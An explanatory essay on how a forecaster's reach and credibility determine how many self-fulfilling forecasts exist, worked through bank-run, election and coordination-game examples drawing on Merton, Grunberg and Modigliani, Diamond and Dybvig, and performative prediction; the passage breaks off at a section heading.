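# How a forecaster's reach and credibility widen the range of forecasts that would come true

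## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about people, unlike one about the weather, can change the outcome, because those people may hear it and react. Suppose that an unknown blogger and a forecaster whom everyone trusts each predict that a bank will fail this month. Only a few hundred people read the blogger, and hardly any of them keep money at the bank, so the post has no effect on whether it fails. Almost every depositor reads the trusted forecaster. They rush to withdraw their money, the bank cannot turn its loans into cash fast enough, and it fails, even if it was sound the day before. If the same forecaster had said that the bank was safe, the depositors would have left their money there, and that forecast would have been right too.

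A little-known forecaster has essentially only one accurate forecast to make, which is the one that describes what was going to happen anyway. When a forecaster is trusted and widely consulted, there may be several different forecasts, each of which would come true if made. Whether there are depends largely on how people react to what they believe.

### Influence, response and self-consistency

A forecast's effect on an outcome depends on how many of the people involved hear it and how much weight they give it. Among the people whose actions affect the outcome, *reach*, r, is the share who hear the forecast. Readers who bank elsewhere don't count, however many there are. *Credibility*, c, is the weight, from 0 to 1, that those who hear the forecast give it when they act. The forecaster's *influence* is λ = r × c. If 80% of the depositors hear a forecast and give it half weight, λ is 0.4.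 If one depositor in a thousand reads the blogger and gives the post a tenth of full weight, λ is 0.0001.

The *baseline*, p0, is the bank's chance of failing without any forecast. The *response function*, f, gives its chance of failing after a forecast is published, so if the forecaster announces the probability q, the bank fails with probability f(q). Take a bank with a baseline of 4%, where deposit insurance keeps most customers fairly calm. A bad forecast from the trusted source makes this bank's failure more likely but not certain. Every ten percentage points in the announced probability add five points to the actual one, so f(q) = 0.04 + 0.5q. The blogger's response function is nearly flat.

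| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance after the blogger's post | Actual chance after the trusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 4% | 4% | 6% |
| 8% | 4% | 8% |
| 60% | 4% | 34% |
| 100% | 4% | 54% |

The blogger can be right only by saying 4%. If the trusted forecaster says 4%, which was correct before publication, the risk rises to 6% and the forecast is too low. Correcting it to 6% raises the risk to 7%. A forecast of 8% remains accurate once published, since 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.08. A forecast for which f(q) = q is called *self-consistent*, or a fixed point of f. This one is also *stable*, meaning that a forecaster who starts a little way off and keeps re-forecasting (6%, 7%, 7.5% and so on) gets closer to it. Here, influence has moved the accurate forecast from 4% to 8% without adding a second one.

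Accuracy, self-consistency and self-fulfilment are easy to confuse. A forecast is accurate if it matches the event's actual probability. The 4% forecast is accurate as long as it stays unpublished. (Nobody can check a probability against a single bank, so the usual test is calibration: events that a forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen about 4% of the time.) A forecast is self-consistent if it is still accurate after people have read it. A *self-fulfilling* forecast is self-consistent and is accurate partly because somebody announced it. The 8% forecast is self-fulfilling because the risk would have been 4% without it. The forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is accurate and self-consistent, but it is not self-fulfilling because announcing it doesn't affect the sunrise. A *self-defeating* forecast becomes less accurate when it is announced, as when news of an empty road leads drivers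 to fill it.

### From Morgenstern to the replies of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that the tools of economic theory and statistics could not by themselves make economic forecasting possible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) reconstruct his reasoning in *Performative Prediction*, a forecast published with authority and reach sets off economic activity that changes what was forecast and so makes the forecast wrong. Morgenstern also saw that the strength of this effect differs between a single monopoly forecast and several competing ones. He concluded that influence leaves the forecaster with no accurate forecast at all, which is almost the opposite of the idea that influence widens the range of forecasts that would come true.

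In *Reflexive Prediction*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) later described the regress behind this pessimism. The forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for the public's reaction, but the public then reacts to the adjusted forecast and makes it wrong again, and so on without end.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) tells a parable set in 1932 about the Last National Bank, which is flourishing until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. "Once believed by enough depositors", the rumour makes the bank insolvent within the week. The word "enough" implies a threshold, and a rumour crosses it through reach and credibility. Merton contrasts this with astronomers' predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy is a false description of a situation that becomes true through the behaviour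 it provokes. The 8% forecast fits this definition, since 8% was the wrong figure for the bank until somebody published it. Merton adds that the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right, so a good record cannot by itself show whether a forecaster foresaw events or helped to cause them. Because the bank is invented, the story is evidence for a mechanism rather than for how often it operates. A footnote names the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", but does not develop it.

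Two replies to the pessimists appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied the price of a commodity, which depends on what suppliers expect it to be. Herbert Simon studied election polls, where voters may flock to the leader (the bandwagon effect) or rally to the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which nobody affected sees, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can come true even though it alters events. They and Simon concluded that a correct public prediction exists whenever the outcome stays within bounds and the response function is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

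### The curve and the diagonal

For a single probability, the proof that a self-consistent forecast exists can be drawn, an approach Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit to Simon. The drawing is a square with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. The response function f is a continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, which is at 0 on the left edge, and ends on or below it, because the diagonal reaches 1 on the right edge. The curve must therefore meet the diagonal, and any point where it does is a self-consistent forecast. In symbols, f(q) − q is at least 0 at q = 0 and at most 0 at q = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 for some q from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for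 several quantities at once.

The regress is not an obstacle. Suppose drivers avoid a road in exact proportion to the announced chance of a jam, so that f(q) = 1 − q. Announcing 90% produces a 10% chance and announcing 10% produces a 90% chance, so a forecaster who starts at either figure and keeps correcting it will alternate between the two forever. But 50% is self-consistent, and a forecaster who knows f can solve for it and announce it straight away. Grunberg and Modigliani called it a tempting mistake to think, as the philosopher Roger Buck had, that the theorem requires a series of corrections that converges.

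Knowing f is a demanding requirement, though. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in the 1954 model the forecaster has to know every equation of the market and also how far suppliers will believe the forecast. The price depends on how much they believe it, so each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. The same is true of the insured bank. If depositors reacted half as strongly, f(q) would be 0.04 + 0.25q and the self-consistent forecast would be about 5.3% instead of 8%. A forecaster who understands banking perfectly will therefore still publish the wrong number if they misjudge their own credibility.

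Continuity can also fail. If the central bank rescues the troubled bank whenever the published risk is 50% or more, and otherwise lets it fail, the actual risk is 100% after any forecast below 50% and 0% after any other. The curve jumps over the diagonal, so no forecast is self-consistent. The problem is not limited to contrived cases. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) used a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction is based on a very narrow class of data.

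A forecaster who is willing to randomise can get round the jump. In the rescue example, if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49.9% and 50%, the bank will fail half the time, so over many such banks "about 50%" is a calibrated forecast. Only a test fine enough to separate 49.9% from 50% would detect the miscalibration. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved a general result of this kind that doesn't require the response function to be continuous or known to the forecaster in advance. The method takes an algorithm that stays calibrated even when an adversary picks the outcomes, runs it on observed reactions, and converts its output into one randomised predictor. The predictor's error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The 1954 papers had shown only that a correct forecast exists,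 and Perdomo shows how to find one efficiently. Perdomo also warns that forecasts can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

### At least one, but how many?

The pencil argument guarantees that the curve meets the diagonal at least once, but it doesn't limit the number of meetings. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, specifies "at least one correct prediction". A gently sloping line crosses the diagonal once, while an S-shaped curve can cross it three times. If the curve runs along the diagonal, the event happens with whatever probability the forecaster names, so every forecast is self-consistent, including an uninformative 50% and a 0% or 100% that always comes true.

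Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives an example with three crossings. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. How hard everybody works and how much money arrives depend on the answer. A forecast of 10% or 90% would come true if announced, and so would 80%, though precariously. The question gives no ground for choosing among the three. Heitzig says that the trouble with self-consistency is "not existence but multiplicity", and takes several solutions to be the usual case. That seems too strong in general, since the insured bank has a single solution even when the forecaster has plenty of influence. The number of solutions depends on how steeply people react to the forecast, which in turn depends on the forecaster's reach and credibility.

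Other parts of the claim come from *performative prediction*, the machine-learning study of predictions that change the data they are later judged against. Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues founded the field in 2020. It replaces the response function for one number with a distribution map, which assigns to each predictive model the data that will arise once the model is in use. For example, if a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and so displays it prominently, a click becomes more likely. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from its use. Such a model is the counterpart of a self-consistent forecast. Performative prediction deals with many individual predictions rather than the one central forecast of an aggregate that the older economics studied.

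Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tie the strength of the effect to the predictor's "scale, reach, and visibility". A traffic service with millions of users shapes the traffic it predicts. If it loses some of those users to a rival, its predictions affect traffic less, and the best prediction for it to publish may change. They measure this influence as performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by any action open to it. In a simple market model, a monopolist has the most performative power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. This supports the claim that reach increases a predictor's influence, but it doesn't show that more influence widens the range of forecasts that would come true, because a predictor can influence people strongly and still have only one such forecast.

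Palacio-Vera's paper explicitly states the other half, about several forecasts, for a population in which everybody does what they expect the others to do. A continuum of outcomes can then sustain itself, and a fully believed forecaster can make different ones happen by announcing them. The model requires full belief. If the forecaster announces that seven-eighths of people will cooperate and only half that share do, the public forecast is wrong, although the forecaster could still have correctly predicted the result of seven-sixteenths in private.

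Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, give an example in which a trusted forecaster could make either of two predictions and be right. People ask a "highly trusted oracle", an AI system that only answers questions, about the stock market. If it predicts a rise, they buy and prices go up. If it predicts a fall, they sell and prices go down. Hudson and Treutlein ask how the oracle is to choose between the two predictions. The example assumes the trust and doesn't explain how the traders reason. For instance, it leaves out traders who think the predicted price is too high and sell as prices rise. With enough such traders, the response curve flattens, and one of the two predictions may no longer come true if the oracle makes it.

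## From one accurate forecast to several

The response functions so far have had the forecaster's influence built into them. Separating it out makes it possible to see what happens as reach and credibility grow. Imagine that every depositor hears the forecast and believes it completely, and write g(q) for the bank's chance of failing in that case after an announcement of q. A real forecaster has only part of this effect, so the response function is a weighted average of the baseline and the full reaction:

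f(q) = (1 − λ)p0 + λg(q), where λ = r × c

The chance stays at p0 when λ is 0, because nobody reacts, and equals g(q) when λ is 1. The insured bank fits this formula. If its forecaster has an influence of 0.625 and the full reaction is g(q) = 0.04 + 0.8q, the average is the same 0.04 + 0.5q as before.

### A small influence leaves little room

Suppose that q is self-consistent, so that q = (1 − λ)p0 + λg(q). Subtracting p0 from both sides gives

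q − p0 = λ(g(q) − p0)

Since g(q) and p0 are both probabilities, they differ by at most 1, so q is at most λ away from the baseline. If q1 and q2 are both self-consistent forecasts, subtracting one equation from the other removes the baseline and leaves q1 − q2 = λ(g(q1) − g(q2)), so the two forecasts are at most λ apart. This bound holds whatever the shape of g, whether depositors who believe the forecast panic at 10% or stay calm until 90%.

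With an influence of 0.02 and a baseline of 50%, every accurate forecast lies between 49% and 51%. With a baseline of 30%, they all lie between 29.4% and 31.4%. For the blogger, whose influence is 0.0001, the interval is a hundredth of a percentage point wide. Such an interval could in principle contain several self-consistent forecasts, but nobody would notice the difference between them. Even distinguishing a true 49% from a true 51% takes the records of a few thousand comparable banks.

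Most market forecasters probably have little effect on the outcomes they forecast. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) compares them to a ship's captain, whose warning has no effect on the iceberg. The market rarely reacts to one investment manager, but many people and organisations react to well-known prophets with good records.

### How steep the reaction has to be

The λ bound limits how far apart the accurate forecasts can be, but their number depends on the slope of the response function, which is λ times the slope of g. A slope of 2 means that raising the announced probability by one percentage point raises the actual probability by two.

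If λ times the steepest slope of g is below 1, the curve always climbs more slowly than the diagonal, so the gap f(q) − q falls steadily as q rises and can equal zero only once. If g is also continuous, the gap equals zero at least once, by the pencil argument, so there is exactly one self-consistent forecast. For the insured bank, λ times the slope is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is why 8% was the only self-consistent forecast. A forecaster with an influence of 0.02 could have several only if the slope of g reached 50 somewhere, so that one extra point in a fully believed forecast added about fifty points to the risk.

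*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the same condition for forecasts over any number of outcomes. The results of any two different announcements must be closer together than the announcements themselves, by at least some fixed proportion. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed point, and each round of re-forecasting gets closer to it. For a single probability, only an upward slope can produce more than one accurate forecast, because when people react against the forecast, the curve slopes downwards and crosses the rising diagonal only once, however steep it is.

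Influence alone therefore does not guarantee more than one accurate forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a rule under which the true probability moves towards whatever the expert announces. In the present notation, g(q) = q, so a fully believed forecast comes true and f(q) = (1 − λ)p0 + λq. The slope is λ, so for any influence below 1 the only self-consistent forecast is the baseline, p0. A forecaster with an influence of 0.99 could move the event's probability almost anywhere by announcing a false figure, but would still have only one exactly accurate forecast, the same one as the blogger. At λ = 1, the curve lies along the diagonal and every forecast is self-consistent.

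More than one forecast can be accurate below λ = 1 only if people react more than proportionally to the forecast, at least over part of the range. Brock and Durlauf (1995), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, reached a similar result without a forecaster. In their models, other people's choices influence each person's choice, and an average level of behaviour is self-consistent if expecting it leads people to produce it. Several such averages exist once the social influence passes a threshold.

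### A bank that could go either way

Consider an uninsured bank with a baseline of 50%, and suppose that its depositors' full reaction is

g(q) = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

This formula squares the odds. A fully believed forecast of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) produces odds of 9 to 1, which is a 90% chance of failure. A forecast of 25% produces a 10% chance, and a forecast of 50% produces a 50% chance. The curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, where its slope is 2. The uniqueness condition therefore holds when λ is below 0.5.

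The self-consistent forecasts can be found exactly. Write q as 0.5 + u, so that u is the distance from an even chance. A little algebra turns g(q) − 0.5 into 2u/(1 + 4u²), and self-consistency becomes

u = 2λu / (1 + 4u²)

One solution is u = 0, which is the forecast of 50%. Otherwise, dividing by u gives 1 + 4u² = 2λ, and so

q = 0.5 ± √((λ − 0.5)/2)

When λ is 0.5 or less, the number under the root is negative or zero, so there are no additional accurate forecasts. Above 0.5, there are two more, one on each side of 50%, and they move further from 50% as λ increases. They are about 28% and 72% at λ = 0.6, and about 11% and 89% at λ = 0.8.

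If a forecaster reaches 90% of the depositors and they give the forecast only half weight, influence is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and 50% is the only accurate forecast. If the same forecaster's credibility rises to 0.9, influence rises to 0.81, and forecasts of 11%, 50% and 89% would all come true, even though nothing about the bank has changed. Because influence is a product, a high value of one factor can't make up for too low a value of the other. A forecaster whom everyone believes but only 45% of depositors hear also has only one accurate forecast. If reach and credibility are equal, each has to be above about 0.71 for more than one forecast to be accurate.

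The three forecasts differ in how stable they are under small errors. *Coordination Failures and Stackelberg Leadership in Housing Development with Network Effects* (2026), which models housing supply, gives a rule for judging stability from the graph. A crossing is stable if the curve crosses the diagonal from above, because small disturbances then die out. If the curve crosses from below, disturbances grow, and the crossing is a threshold, with outcomes on each side moving toward the stable point on that side.

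For the bank, the slope is 2λ at 50% and (1 − λ)/λ at each outer forecast. When λ is above 0.5, the first slope is above 1 and the outer slopes are below 1. With λ = 0.8, they are 1.6 and 0.25. If the forecaster means to say 50% but publishes 52%, the chance of failure becomes 53.2%. Correcting the forecast to 53.2% raises the chance to 55.1%, and further corrections raise it to 58%, 63%, 69% and eventually 89%. If the forecaster had published 48% instead, the corrections would have led down to 11%. Near 89%, each correction removes about three-quarters of the remaining error.

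The forecast that matches the underlying facts is therefore the hard one to keep accurate. It is perfectly accurate if the forecaster announces it exactly and never revises it, but its instability matters when forecasters revise their forecasts and readers respond to each revision, as with opinion polls or market prices.

### When the facts lean one way

An even baseline is the most favourable case for having several accurate forecasts. If the bank would instead fail with a probability of 30% when nobody published anything, and the depositors' reaction g were the same as before, the extra pair of accurate forecasts would appear only when λ exceeds about 0.733. At that threshold, the curve just touches the diagonal at about 68%, and at higher λ the point of contact splits into two crossings.

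| Influence λ | Accurate forecasts, baseline 50% | Accurate forecasts, baseline 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 29.7% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 28%, 50%, 72% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 11%, 50%, 89% | 6%, 57%, 83% |
| 1 | 0%, 50%, 100% | 0%, 50%, 100% |

At λ = 0.6, a forecaster has three accurate forecasts for the balanced bank and one for the safer bank. The uniqueness condition guarantees a single accurate forecast only up to λ = 0.5 because it allows for the worst possible baseline. A bank with better prospects still has only one at somewhat higher values of λ. The threshold rises from 0.5 at a baseline of 50% to about 0.67 at 40%, 0.73 at 30% and 0.81 at 10%, so most of the increase comes from the first small departure from an even chance. The thresholds are the same for baselines equally far above 50%.

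When the facts are lopsided, it takes more influence to create a second accurate forecast, but influence still moves the single accurate forecast further in the direction the facts already favor. For the safer bank, that forecast falls from 30% to 13% as λ goes from 0 to 0.6, because depositors who read a reassuring forecast leave their money in the bank, which makes it safer still.

Even a baseline of zero gives only limited protection. With this g, a bank that had no chance of failing by itself would still have a self-consistent forecast of failure at about 71% if the forecaster's influence reached 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83. Whether this is realistic depends on whether depositors who fully believed the forecast could make any bank fail. For many events, belief alone couldn't cause the outcome, and g should then be low and flat.

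Finding the high forecast also takes deliberate effort. With λ = 0.8 and a baseline of 30%, the 6% and 83% forecasts are stable and 57% is the threshold between them. If the forecaster first publishes the private estimate of 30%, the risk falls to 18%. Repeatedly correcting the forecast to match the new risk gives 18%, 10% and 7%, approaching 6%. To reach 83%, the forecaster would have to either start this process above 57%, nearly twice the baseline, or know the response function well enough to solve for 83% directly.

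### Does the formula matter?

The averaging formula treats half-belief as though half of the readers believed the forecast completely and the rest ignored it. Readers may instead move their own estimates part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose that people who hear nothing expect the event with probability p0, and that people who hear the forecast move a fraction c of the distance from p0 to q. The response function is then

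f(q) = (1 − r)g(p0) + r·g((1 − c)p0 + cq)

The forecast q now appears inside g, but the slope still scales with r × c. By the chain rule, it equals r × c times the slope of g at the readers' revised estimate, so it can't exceed λ times the steepest slope of g. The uniqueness condition is the same as before. For the balanced bank, the threshold is also the same, with one accurate forecast up to λ = 0.5 and three above it. The outer two are at 0.5 ± √((λ − 0.5)/2)/c.

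Dividing by c means that reach and credibility are no longer interchangeable. Two forecasters who each have an influence of 0.6 can now have different outer forecasts. If 60% of depositors hear the forecast and believe it completely, the outer forecasts are 28% and 72%, as they were under the averaging formula. If all depositors hear it and give it 60% weight, the outer forecasts are 13% and 87%. In that case, announcing 87% moves everyone's estimate from 50% to about 72%, and squaring the odds of that estimate gives an actual risk of 87%.

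These two forecasts are 75 points apart, which is more than λ, so the λ bound doesn't carry over to this version. What does carry over is that two accurate forecasts can differ by at most r, since the people who hear nothing behave the same way in both cases. A forecaster with very little influence still has only one, and it lies within λ times the steepest slope of g from the event's chance without a forecast. At λ = 0.02 in the bank example, that is within four points instead of two. (In this version, the chance without a forecast is g(p0), which for an expectation of 30% is about 16%. The two formulas agree on the baseline only if people's unprompted expectations are themselves self-consistent, as 50% is here.)

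Both formulas also assume that moving a small share of the people changes the probability only a little. This assumption fails when a few people can decide the outcome. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) describes a presidential election in which the decided voters favour Smith by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Smith loses only if all ten coins land for Jones, so Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9%. A respected analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win. A bandwagon effect brings out 18 extra voters for Jones, which raises Jones's chance of winning to above 99.9%.

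Kopec uses the example to argue that a prediction should count as reflexive whenever publishing it changes the event's probability, even slightly, and not only when publication is certain to reverse the outcome. The example also shows that the number of people a forecaster sways can be a poor measure of influence. In an electorate of 100 million, 18 people are fewer than one in five million, yet they change the probability by almost 100 percentage points. If a forecast of a Smith victory would bring out Smith's supporters instead, the analyst has two forecasts that would very probably come true, despite having a following too small for any survey to detect. Similarly, a forecast that sways only a few depositors could determine whether a bank with almost no spare cash fails.

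The bound therefore has to depend on how far the forecaster can move the event's probability, regardless of how many people it takes to move it. This bound holds for any response function. If q1 and q2 are both self-consistent, then q1 − q2 = f(q1) − f(q2), so they can differ by no more than the largest change in the event's probability that changing the announcement can produce. In large crowds where no small group is decisive, λ is a reasonable proxy for that largest change. It can be a poor proxy in a very close contest, where even a little-known forecaster may have more than one accurate forecast.

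### More forecasts, or forecasts further apart

A "wider range" of accurate forecasts could mean that there are more of them or that they are further apart. For the balanced bank, the number of accurate forecasts goes from one to three as λ passes 0.5, then stays at three as the forecaster's influence increases further. The distance between the outer two is √(2λ − 1), which grows from zero at λ = 0.5 to 45 points at λ = 0.6, 77 points at λ = 0.8 and the full 100 points at λ = 1.

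For somebody who cares about what happens to the bank, the distance between the accurate forecasts matters more than their number. A forecaster with an influence of 0.51 has three accurate forecasts, 43%, 50% and 57%, so choosing among them changes the bank's prospects only modestly. With an influence of 0.95, the choice is between near-certain survival and near-certain failure. The distance between accurate forecasts is also different from their distance from the baseline. The insured bank's forecaster affected the outcome but couldn't choose it, because only one forecast was accurate.

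If a forecast only has to be close to the true probability, any amount of influence widens the range of accurate forecasts. When g(q) = q, only the baseline is self-consistent, and the error of any other forecast is (1 − λ) times its distance from the baseline. If a forecast counts as right when it is within one percentage point of the true probability, a forecaster with no influence has to be within one point of the baseline. With an influence of 0.9, being within ten points is enough. With an influence of 0.98 and a baseline of 50%, every forecast from 0% to 100% counts as right, although only 50% is exactly right.

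The supplement to the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues contains a similar case in which the curve rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 80%, then stays flat. The only self-consistent forecast is 80%. But announcing 10% produces an actual probability of 12.1%, so a forecast 70 percentage points below the self-consistent one is wrong by only about two.

The uniqueness condition therefore matters less in practice. A slope just below 1 guarantees that only one forecast is exactly accurate, but checking forecasts against outcomes can rarely distinguish it from the wide range of forecasts that are almost accurate. The forecaster then has nearly as much freedom as one with several exactly accurate forecasts. The λ bound is less sensitive to small errors. At λ = 0.02, allowing a one-point error adds only about a point to each end of the interval, because the forecast can hardly change the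 event's probability.

### Two ready-made curves

The squared-odds formula is convenient, and the reaction it describes is strong. Other authors have published curves with three crossings that they built without reference to reach and credibility, so those curves are a useful check on how much influence three crossings require.

One of them is the curve behind Heitzig's startup, with its self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90%. It is a polynomial with slopes of about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79 at the three crossings. The forecasts of 10% and 90% are therefore stable, and 80% is the threshold between them, which is why it would come true only precariously. Without a usable answer from the oracle, the startup's chance of success is 40%. This is below the threshold, so re-forecasting from there leads down through 31%, 23% and 17% to the pessimistic forecast of 10%. The optimistic forecasts would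 be just as accurate, but a forecaster who started from the facts and corrected in small steps would never find them. (Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities so that it has no choice to make.)

Heitzig chose the polynomial so that it would cross the diagonal at those three points, so the example shows that several accurate forecasts are possible but gives no evidence about how often real startups are like this. If Heitzig's curve is the full reaction g, and we mix in the 40% baseline for people who don't hear or don't believe the forecast, the accurate forecasts near 80% and 90% disappear as soon as influence falls below about 0.99. Between those two points the curve rises less than half a percentage point above the diagonal, so a very small pull towards the baseline brings it back below. Almost everyone would therefore have to read and trust the founder's oracle for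 it to have more than one accurate answer.

Oesterheld and colleagues' main example is a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction when they decide whether to withdraw their money, and predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The curve is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The curve's slope is 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%, so 10% and 90% are stable and 60% is not. We again assume that the curve describes the reaction to a newspaper that everyone reads and believes. Its steepest slope is about 1.245, so a newspaper with an influence below 0.80 has only one accurate forecast, whatever the bank's baseline is. If the baseline is 10%, the two alarming accurate forecasts exist only when the newspaper's influence is above about 0.97.

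These thresholds are much higher than the balanced bank's 0.5 because the newspaper's readers react less strongly once they believe a forecast. They turn a forecast of 75% into a risk of about 77%, whereas the squared-odds formula turns it into a risk of 90%. More than one forecast can be accurate only if the forecaster has high influence and people's reaction clearly overshoots the forecast.

### Several forecasters at once

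Audiences often hear from more than one forecaster. Together, these forecasters may have several accurate forecasts even if each would have only one alone. The mathematics comes from performative prediction, where retraining a model on data it has influenced corresponds to re-forecasting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the basic theorem for one predictor, which says that retraining converges to a unique stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β measures how strongly a change in the data pulls on the model, and γ measures how sharply the model's losses rise as it moves away from its best setting. Each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable one by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio plays the same role as λ times the steepest slope of g.

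Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, extend the condition to any number of predictors. They arrange the effects in a matrix whose entries measure how far one predictor's published model can move another's best response. They replace the single ratio with the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per round in the long run as it passes around the network. If the spectral radius is below 1, there is exactly one stable combination of models, and retraining reaches it from any starting point. Above 1, this is no longer guaranteed. They prove that in some such systems every predictor that learns only from its own local information will keep accumulating losses for a long time, but they do not prove this for all systems above the threshold.

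Suppose ten forecasters each have an influence of 0.06 on the balanced bank, perhaps because each has a separate tenth of the depositors as readers and all have the same credibility of 0.6. Each is far below the threshold of 0.5, but together their influence is 0.6, and the spectral radius is 10 × 0.06 × 2 = 1.2. All ten are right if they all announce 72%, or if they all announce 28%. But with the other nine forecasts held fixed, the λ bound confines each forecaster's accurate forecasts to a band six points wide. If nine announce 72% and the tenth announces the 50% that the facts support, the bank's chance of failing is about 70%, so the tenth is wrong by about 20 points while the other nine are nearly right.

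## Why a believed forecast can settle a coordination game

More than one forecast can be accurate only if people overreact to what they believe. Even sensible bank customers do so, because each customer's best choice depends on what the others choose. A depositor who stays earns interest if few others withdraw, but gets only what remains, which may be nothing, if many do. This is a *coordination game*, in which each person does best by doing what enough others do, so several outcomes can sustain themselves. Because most depositors either take their money out or leave it in, a small change in belief can lead a customer to withdraw, and a few more withdrawals can cause the bank to fail.

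### A bank that fails at 40%

Suppose that a bank fails if 40% of its depositors withdraw. Ten per cent need their money and will withdraw whatever anybody forecasts. The other 90% withdraw only if they believe a forecast that the bank will fail. If a forecaster reaches a share r of the depositors, and everyone who hears the forecast believes it completely, a forecast of failure brings withdrawals to at most

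10% + 90% × r

A forecaster who reaches 20% of depositors can raise withdrawals to at most 28%. The bank survives that, so "the bank will survive" is the only accurate forecast. A forecaster who reaches 50% can raise withdrawals to 55% and break the bank by predicting that it will fail. If the same forecaster predicts survival, only the 10% who withdraw regardless do so, and that forecast is accurate too. Both forecasts can come true once the forecaster's reach, r, is one third, because 10% + 90% × r then equals the 40% needed to break the bank.

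If a bank fails when a share F of its depositors withdraws, and a share a would withdraw regardless of the forecast, a forecast of failure needs a reach of at least (F − a)/(1 − a) to come true. This threshold depends heavily on how close the bank already is to failing.

| Withdraw anyway | Bank fails at | Reach at which a forecast of failure comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 78% |
| 10% | 40% | 33% |
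| 30% | 40% | 14% |
| 38% | 40% | 3% |
| 45% | 40% | The bank fails whatever anybody forecasts |

When a bank is close to failing, even a forecaster with a small following could predict either failure or survival and be right. A famous forecaster may still have only one accurate forecast for a bank with plenty of cash.

At a reach of 50% and full credibility, the two accurate forecasts are 0% and 100%. They are twice as far apart as the λ bound allows because a few people can make the outcome jump, as in Kopec's election. In practice, nobody knows a bank's exact breaking point, and some depositors panic more easily than others. This uncertainty and the differences among depositors both smooth the jump into an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle, like the curve given by the squared-odds formula.

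### Where the breaking point comes from

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) traces bank runs to the mismatch between on-demand deposits and loans that are slow to sell. The standard model of these runs comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig 1983). Depositors put in money before they know whether they will need it early. The bank invests it in projects that pay well after two periods but return only the original sum if stopped after one. It promises people who withdraw early a little more than they put in, which insures them against needing the money early.

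Some illustrative figures produce the 40% bank. Let each £1 grow to £2 over two periods, and let the bank promise £1.43 to anyone who withdraws after one. If only the 10% who need cash withdraw, the rest end up with about £1.90 each. If everybody withdraws, the bank can raise £1 per depositor and owes £1.43, so the last 30% in the queue get nothing. In general, if a share f withdraws early, those who wait receive

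2(1 − 1.43f)/(1 − f)

Waiting pays £1.43 when f is 40%. If 28% withdraw, waiting pays £1.67, so the people who withdrew because they believed the forecast of failure would have received more by waiting. If 55% withdraw, waiting pays only 95p, so they were right to withdraw.

These payoffs also show why depositors react so sharply to a change in belief. Withdrawing gives a sure £1.43, halfway between £1.90 and 95p, so a depositor who can wait should withdraw if a run of that size seems more likely than not. Suppose half the depositors hear a forecast of certain failure, having otherwise expected no run. If they give the forecast a weight of 0.4, those who can wait all stay, and withdrawals remain at 10%. If they give it 0.6, they all leave, and withdrawals reach 55%, the same level as if they fully believed the forecast.

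Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which each person's choice is best given everyone else's. In the good one only people who need cash withdraw, and in the other everyone rushes to withdraw. They suggest that an event everyone observes, such as "a negative government forecast, or even sunspots", could determine which one occurs. The event need not be related to the bank's condition.

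The bank can also remove the bad equilibrium by announcing that it will stop paying out once 30% of depositors have withdrawn. A depositor who waits is then sure of at least £1.63, so nobody who can wait has a reason to run, whatever the others do. Only one forecast can then come true, however much depositors trust the forecaster. As Diamond and Dybvig point out, this works perfectly only when the bank knows how many people will need cash in a normal period. If that number varies, stopping payments can leave people who need cash without it, and government deposit insurance works better.

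### Sceptics may have to run too

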